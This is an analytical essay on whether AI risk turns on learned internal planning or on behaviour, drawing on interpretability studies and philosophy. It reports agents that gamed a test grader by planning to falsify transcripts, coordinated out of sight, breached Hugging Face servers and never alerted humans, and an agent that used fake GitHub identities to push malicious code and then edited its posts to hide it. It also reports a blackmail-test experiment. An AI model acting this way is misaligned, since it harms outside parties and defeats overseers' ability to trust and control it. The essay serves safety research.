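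*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) sets out this view in detail. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. The resulting network does not have to be an optimiser. An image classifier, for instance, can apply learned rules without searching. But training might also find a network that runs its own search. The paper calls this learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it is one level below the training process.

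The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did that. The same is true of the lookup robot in the corridor.

### When training might produce a search

Training can prepare good responses in advance, or it can produce a network that works them out when it needs them. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of candidates that remain, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each require a different policy. Building a search procedure into the network costs f(x) bits and gives the network x bits of optimization in every situation it meets. Training divides what is left among the N situations. The best value of x is the one that maximizes

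(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses ten bits of training, the network can have at most 100 bits of search. With five situations, prepared responses alone provide 200 bits for each, which is more than search can provide. With 100 situations, they provide only ten bits for each, while search still provides 100. This suggests that varied environments favour learned optimisers. The real effect is probably smaller, because real situations overlap and a rule learned in one often helps in another.

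Training might also produce search if it favours simple solutions. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn through a long maze, so training might find the general method even if it only ever uses one maze. A third reason applies directly to language models, which have to predict what people do or write. People often act as optimisers, so predicting them may require some machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which the model could then use for its own choices.

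Other conditions make a network less likely to learn search. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than none. Limits on how long a network can compute before answering also favour prepared responses, although being able to store intermediate results loosens those limits. In 2019 Hubinger and his colleagues considered the conditions "very poorly understood" and said that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers.

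### A goal that training did not specify

Training selects networks by their score, so it cannot distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same score. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and both objectives earn the full reward. If the agent has learned to look for red things and its operators later move it to mazes with blue doors and red furniture, it will find its way efficiently to the furniture.

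"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the learned objective match the training objective. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what people want. An engineer who solved the outer problem perfectly could still end up with the furniture-seeking agent.

Hubinger and his colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. It produced brains that plan, but people use those plans to pursue other things they care about, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and his colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and offer it mainly to explain the idea.

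The maze example also shows why people who hold this view want to look inside a network. A network that relies only on prepared rules will probably wander or get stuck in an unfamiliar maze. A network that searches can apply its objective to the new layout, so it may remain competent while pursuing the wrong thing. Testing it in 10,000 more mazes with red doors would not show which objective it has. Someone who could read the objective from its activations could predict how it would respond to blue doors without testing it on them.

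In the most worrying version, a network behaves well in training because doing so serves a different objective. Hubinger and his colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also described it.

This argument assumes that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and his colleagues call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of optimization they fear. When they wrote, they also had no clear example of a learned optimizer to study. Researchers have since looked for planning inside several networks.

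### Chess without the search program

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

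"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela Chess Zero on positions chosen to be hard to judge without looking ahead. The paper started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle had a winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply.

The researchers' main intervention, activation patching, used two versions of each board: the original and one with a small change that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on the original board while replacing the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed board. When they did this at layer 10 to the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.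 Apart from that square, the changed square and the square where the first move would land, the most influential square had an average effect of 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. When they set this single connection to zero, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. In another test, they stopped the network from using information about what the piece could do after the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the landing square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

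These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in hard puzzles. They are weaker evidence about ordinary positions, and the researchers did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, although its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

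The network's developers trained it to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier model, much as LeCun proposes to train a policy on the plans of a slower planner. The network seems to have learned to do some of the looking ahead itself, which is more than the habits one might expect from such training.

The network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and his colleagues' analyses on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and been overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. Someone trying to predict behaviour from internal structure could therefore identify the look-ahead mechanism correctly and still predict the wrong move, unless they also knew which of the network's computations would prevail.

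### Plans in a box-pushing game

The chess network learned from the results of searches, so an agent that learned only from reward would be better evidence that planning can arise without a planner to copy. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

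The agent has no explicit world model. Its network has three recurrent layers, which keep a memory, and runs them three times before each move. This gives it the memory and extra computing time that Hubinger and his colleagues thought would favour a learned search. In earlier experiments, agents of this type did better at Sokoban than MuZero, which searches with an explicit model.

Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They trained small linear probes on the activations for each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the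 board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, covering the rest of the level.

The arrows also changed before the agent moved. In some levels, they first showed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. In others, the agent reassigned boxes to different targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which the researchers compare to a parallel search from both ends. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows became more accurate. The agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only after training had produced clear arrows.

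To test whether the plans mattered, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector that pointed the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors of similar size. When they tried to redirect a box instead of the agent, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

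The interventions leave little doubt that the plans guide the agent. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples of changing arrows. Still, the agent formed plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared or disappeared. Hubinger and his colleagues would expect a network that searches to carry its planning over to new layouts. Bush and his colleagues found signs of planning in one other game, a small version of Pac-Man, but say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

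### Choosing the rhyme first

In March 2025 Anthropic published evidence that language models plan ahead. Critics have concluded otherwise because the models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, when the model reached the break between the lines, it was already preparing to use "rabbit".

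A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a particular concept, and the researchers located the features for the planned word. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model planned for "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They then inserted the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems. The second line ended in the corresponding word in 70% of cases, and the model often rebuilt the whole line to fit. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote about either a green meadow or a white rabbit on a path, depending on which features were inserted. Inserting the features at other points in the text had no effect.

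The model therefore had a target word about one line ahead and chose the words in between to lead to it. It also seems to have represented more than one candidate rhyme, although this doesn't show that it compared the lines each would produce. In the forum discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers describes an even smaller case, in which Claude is asked what to call someone who studies the stars and must settle on "astronomer" before it can choose "an" over "a". The researcher calls this "very, very small scale planning", and points out that training a model to predict the next word well encourages it to learn such planning.

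Other language models may not plan rhymes in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. At the end of the first line, linear probes could read the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information, so probes alone would have wrongly suggested that planning was widespread.

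### Words a model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a more general way to read a language model's intermediate steps. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ it calculates

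J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t,

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The derivative measures how a small change to that vector would affect the final layer at the same position or a later one. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts, so that it reflects the activation's usual effect and not its role in one sentence. Applying J(ℓ) to an activation gives a ranked list of words.

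Researchers can also use the lens to change the model's internal representations. When the model was given a first line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote of "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the vectors for "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the planned ending must have influenced the earlier word.

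Most of the other experiments concern reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In an arithmetic problem with the intermediate results 21 and 42, those numbers rose to the top of the list in the right order before the answer, 49.

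This is good evidence that language models carry out several steps internally. But working out that an animal is a spider is not the same as predicting what an action will cause, and only the rhyme experiment shows the model preparing for its own future output. In another experiment, the prompt named two strategies, repeating a previous choice or switching. Only the strategy that suited the situation appeared strongly in the lens, and replacing it with the other reversed the model's choice. The lens showed which strategy the model had chosen, but not how it had made that decision.

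To test what the model can do without these representations, Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

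The experiment closest to the concern about hidden goals placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company. The model could read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "survival" and "threatening", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the vectors for words associated with being tested. The share of runs in which the model identified the scenario as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs.

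An assessor who looked only at behaviour would have recorded a perfect score on this test. The internal evidence shows that the score depended partly on the model recognising that the situation was artificial. It doesn't show how often the unmodified model would attempt blackmail in a situation it took to be real, because removing the vectors may have had other effects. The modified model still refused in most runs, often giving ethical reasons. Finding the word "leverage" in the model's activations also doesn't show that it had predicted what blackmail would achieve.

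### From looking ahead to general search

The studies differ considerably in how much planning they found.

| Study | Domain | Distance ahead | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Hard chess puzzles | Two moves after the one to be played | Not tested |
| Cruz | Chess | Up to seven moves | Evidence of several sequences |
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban | The rest of the level | Examples of plans being revised |
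| Anthropic's 2025 rhyme study | Couplets | One line | More than one rhyme word, but no comparison shown |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Couplets and short inferences | One line | No comparison shown |

A sceptic can accept every result in the table and still deny that any of these networks is a dangerous planner. Chess and Sokoban have fixed rules, and each network saw the whole board and practised a single game an enormous number of times. The Sokoban agent's activations also have the same grid layout as the board. A rhyme depends mainly on words the model is about to write, so the model can plan it without predicting how anything outside the text will respond. An agent trying to evade its operators would have to predict what they would notice and do, which is much harder.

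The sceptic could add that none of these studies has found a learned optimiser in the strict sense. Hubinger and his colleagues require an internal objective that the network uses to score its options. The researchers found representations of future moves, routes and words, but no such objective. Unless the objective is identified, an inspector could see that the agent in the maze was planning a route and still not know whether its goal was to reach doors or red things.

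Defenders of the view can reply that these experiments show training can produce look-ahead that nobody programmed, in a chess network, a game-playing agent and a language model, and that they were never meant to find a finished schemer. Language-model agents also meet several of the conditions said to favour search. They work on varied tasks, learn from human behaviour and can store intermediate results in their text. Some of their internal representations can also be used to answer different kinds of question. When Gurnee and his colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, the same replacement changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, animals, months and numbers. A general planner would need information that many different operations can use, although having such information doesn't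 make a network a planner.

Defenders can also question whether danger requires general search. A network that could plan well only about computer systems could still seriously damage a company. This seems right, and it makes the sceptic's contrast between narrow and general planning less reassuring. It also means the chess and Sokoban results matter mainly as evidence of what training can do in a domain with enough practice.

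None of these studies located a general search procedure in a frontier model. Gurnee and his colleagues looked inside production models, but they describe what the lens finds as a "bag of concepts". The lens might show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present without showing how the model relates them, so it could miss the structure of a plan. They also found that some well-practised computations bypass these representations, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass them too if training had reinforced it enough.

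A language model has a fixed number of layers, which also limits how many steps an internal search could take before the model produces the next token. To continue for longer, the model has to write text and read it back. A long plan would therefore probably leave some trace in the model's text, though perhaps not one that people could understand.

For current language models, a learned optimiser with a dangerous goal is still a hypothesis. Researchers have not found one, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the most convincing methods require them to know what they are looking for. Bush and colleagues guessed in advance which features of a Sokoban level the agent would use to plan. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that the chess network got wrong, because they could not have known which line of play to look for in its activations. An agent working in a company's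 computer system might be following any of thousands of plans, and nobody has a list of them to check.

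## The case that danger depends on what a system can do

People who judge systems by their behaviour would not need such a list, because they think harm comes from actions. On their view, the risk depends on how reliably a system reaches goals, including goals its operators would not want. They care how a system produces its actions only because this helps predict what it will do next. A company that loses its customer records to an intruder suffers the same harm whether the intruder used a tree search, a partial map of the world or a very long list of rules.

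This view needs a way to say that a system is pursuing a goal without looking inside it. The best-known one comes from philosophy.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. A good chess player can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, though hardly anyone could do so by tracing its circuits.

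Dennett thought that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether it has the right component inside. He set aside trivial cases, such as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, because they predict nothing we didn't already expect of heavy furniture.

The stance works less well as a test. In its usual corridor, the lookup robot behaves as if it wants to reach square 6 without breaking the vase. An observer who relied on that description would wrongly expect the robot to avoid the vase after somebody moved it.

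### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea testable by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

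Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, so that q is 0.1. The two chances swap. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side (p = 0.25). A mouse that starts choosing left after either change is responding to what its choice leads to, and nobody has to examine its brain to find this out. The experimenters don't need to know in advance that it wants cheese either, because they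 can infer this from which changes affect its choice.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for instance over repeated trials. This makes a negative result hard to interpret, since a mouse that keeps going right may not have noticed the change.

The same test can distinguish two of the corridor robots. Suppose someone replaces the vase with a rubber copy that looks identical but can't break, and lets the robots find this out. The robot with the rule "vase ahead: hop" will keep hopping, because it responds to how the vase looks. The search robot, once its table is correct, will walk straight through and save a point.

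Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the finished policy generally is not. They count a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are like the thermostat, since they would change only if engineers retrained them.

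A language model's parameters are also fixed once it is in use. But a language-model agent keeps a record of its run, and this record can change what the agent does next. If the record counts as part of the system, the agent may pass the test without retraining.

Passing the test doesn't make a system dangerous, since the mouse passes too. But passing matters for risk because operators often control a system by changing what its actions achieve, such as by locking a door or cancelling a password. A system that fails will keep trying the old password, while one that passes may look for another way in.

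### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence about how language-model agents respond to such obstacles comes from the July 2026 breach, for which OpenAI's agents were responsible. Two accounts of it appeared in August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

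The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended them to work separately and tried to keep them off the internet. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

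On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store and that it could leave them messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

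Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version, falsify their transcripts, or tamper with the grading. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

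One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The agents developed conventions for reserving and vetoing actions, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One agent volunteered to try to force its own machine to restart and never reported back. Others posted warnings not to repeat the experiment, and the group became much more cautious about forcing restarts.

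The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents targeted the company as a possible source of records of other test runs or clues about the scorer. They found login credentials that were publicly visible online, then used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extend their access. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20.

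### Inferring a motive

METR's investigators used Dennett's stance when they described what the agents believed and wanted, with the agents' written reasoning as extra evidence. They had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another run could help with both.

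Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. One of the company's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

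The classifications deserve some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and METR says it did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully. Still, the agents' actions support them. The agents built easier copies of the test software and practised falsifying transcripts, and it is hard to see why they would do either except to get a passing grade.

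The agents may instead have been repeating habits from training. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had earned rewards for exploiting its environment and had done so more often as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received the reward. Agents had also learned during training to leave notes for each other in shared systems. By July, they may have needed no foresight to probe their environment and look for messages.

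Habit explains some of the later decisions less well. One agent had prepared a program that would run during grading and might have tricked the scorer. Shortly before submitting its work, the agent estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a more than 20% chance of ruining its result, so it deleted the program. The agent appears to have compared predicted outcomes.

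An experiment like the one with the mouse and the cheese could help settle how much the agents relied on such predictions. Researchers could tell half of a new group of agents that nobody will read their transcripts. If those agents submitted their calculated flags and stopped, that would be good evidence that the attack depended on what the agents expected it to achieve. If they kept attacking, habit would look more likely. METR could not have tried this on the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident.

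### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case, in which the institute ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

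The most serious case happened on GitHub, where one agent tried to get an open-source project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

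AISI concludes that the agents did all this to complete the challenge and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, as with the impossible ExploitGym tasks. But agents also behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

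AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so they did not escape from anything. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes therefore doesn't quite fit, although he could still blame the people who chose those settings. AISI also isn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. That uncertainty affects what one can infer from the case about their intentions, but the maintainer was a real person whatever the agents believed.

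### What the incidents prove

Neither OpenAI nor AISI describes a separate component in these systems built to predict future states. So if "world model" means an explicit world model, the incidents are counterexamples to the claim that a system without one cannot pursue goals harmfully. A sceptic could reply that the agents must have had some other kind of world model. That may well be true, but a sceptic who says so can no longer claim that language models have none.

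The agents made predictions constantly, and many were wrong. They expected a scorer that did not exist, and they forecast their machines' next restart from very little data. The incidents therefore don't show that the agents managed without predictive structure. Someone who believes in learned planning can cite these agents as easily as someone who cares only about behaviour. The reports describe what the agents wrote and did, and neither investigation included an analysis of their activations.

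The incidents also do not show that such systems could carry out a catastrophe. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way past the scorer, even though the check they expected did not exist. Many of their runs ended abruptly on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, which left the attack without its organisers. The agents often planned how to get around automated security checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people. The attempt to deceive the maintainer is better evidence of whether such systems can deceive people, and it failed.

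The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards for the test. It later measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task, and found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own preliminary result, but if it holds up, the risk depends on the set-up as well as the model, and "what a system can do" has to mean what it does in a particular set-up.

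However, the agents kept up a coordinated attack for days without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. Staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run on June 27 and decided they did not need to end it. AISI says that in several of its cases, an attempt failed only because individual people were vigilant. A similar attack on a hospital or a power company could do serious damage even if the agents' planning did not improve.

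### Block's lookup table

An old objection to judging minds by behaviour is that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

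Nobody could build this machine. If there were only two sensible choices for each character in a conversation, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 characters, or about 10³⁰¹, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Many of the agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of words or parts of words. Block was arguing about what intelligence means, so his machine only had to be possible in principle.

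Someone who applies the behavioural view only to danger can accept his conclusion. If a table of that size existed and one of its entries broke into a hospital's computers, the table's lack of intelligence would not reduce the harm to the hospital.

A more practical version of the objection, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that systems that behave alike in every test may behave differently elsewhere, as the corridor robots did when someone moved the vase. A model may also behave well only because it recognizes a test. AISI's experience shows that a good record can mislead. It allowed open internet access when it tested earlier generations of models, judging the risk acceptable, and by its own account it was too slow to reconsider as the models became more capable.

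A behaviourist can answer that if two systems act differently outside the tests, they still differ in behaviour, so researchers should test more widely. Changing the effects of a system's actions is a good way to expose prepared responses. Studies of a network's internals can also mislead. For example, researchers found a planned rhyme in the activations of models that did not rely on it. To find out whether a mechanism matters, researchers still have to check what the system does.

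This reply works for situations that testers can stage. They can move a vase repeatedly, but they can't repeatedly give an agent a real opportunity to take over a data centre. They have to extrapolate from milder cases, which requires some reason to think the system will keep behaving the same way. Part of that reason has to come from how the system works, because two systems with identical test results can behave differently in the more serious case. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs on AISI's challenges, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside them.

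## Whether broad competence guarantees a world model

Behavioural tests would support safer predictions about untested situations if passing them required a certain kind of structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out from its choices roughly what each action does in its environment. Measuring such an agent's competence would therefore also provide evidence that it had learned how its environment works.

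### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states. P is the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a state the agent must bring about or an action it must take, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and the depth n of a sequence is the number of subgoals in it. The agent meets an either-or goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, looking for the engineer may be the better choice.

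A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal as an extra input. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If the best policy would repair the machine or report the fault 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or how engineers trained it. The lookup robot in the corridor doesn't qualify, because it has a list for only one goal.

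Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities. A record of the current state, such as the one researchers found in Othello-GPT, would not be enough.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot pushes a door with a stiff latch, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. After each success the robot shuts the door again. A tester gives it an either-or goal: raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then open it more than k times. The robot must push ten times either way and can't influence the latch, so all it can do is choose the likelier result and raise the matching arm, which shows the tester its choice.

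When k is 6, the robot has a 35% chance of success with the left arm and a 65% chance with the right. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when k is 6 or less and its left arm when k is 7 or more. A tester who knew nothing about the latch could still see the switch at 7 and estimate the probability as 7/10.

A robot with a δ of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

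The proof applies this method to every action in every state. At the switching point k*, the probabilities of getting k* or more successes and k* or fewer must each be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.47 when δ is 0.1. The number of successes is rarely far from its average, so k* can't be far from the average either.

### How accurate the model has to be

If P̂ is the tester's estimate of P, the theorem guarantees that

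|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt adds two subgoals to the sequence and the opening signal adds one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. An agent that reliably handles goals of this depth must therefore make choices that distinguish a 50% chance from a 65% chance.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error is at most about 0.0047, which is small in absolute terms but nearly five times P. The agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible and still meet the standard. To reduce the maximum error to half of P, the agent would have to handle goals with a depth of about 8,900, which means more than 4,400 attempts.

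Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need only learn the more common transitions. This is a significant gap in a theorem about dangerous agents, because a system could be competent by this standard and have learned almost nothing about the rare accidents that matter most.

Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a δ of 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. For a P of 0.5, the maximum error is then about 0.22 at a depth of 101 and about 0.022 at a depth of 10,001. However, an imperfect agent's failure rate may rise above any fixed limit as its goals get deeper.

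### Reading models from 20-state agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each length of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps.

The experiment used a simpler set of questions, which compared an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. In the door example, a tester could ask the robot to choose between opening the door three times in a row and having one push fail. The chances are 34% and 30%, so a perfect robot chooses the three openings. With four openings, the chance falls to 24% and the robot chooses the failure. From those two answers alone, the tester can infer that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

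For agents with 500 steps of experience, raising the maximum goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error of the recovered probabilities from 0.171 to 0.155. For agents with 10,000 steps, it reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.031. The improvement was small for the inexperienced agents, presumably because they had learned inaccurate models of their environment and the method recovered those models accurately.

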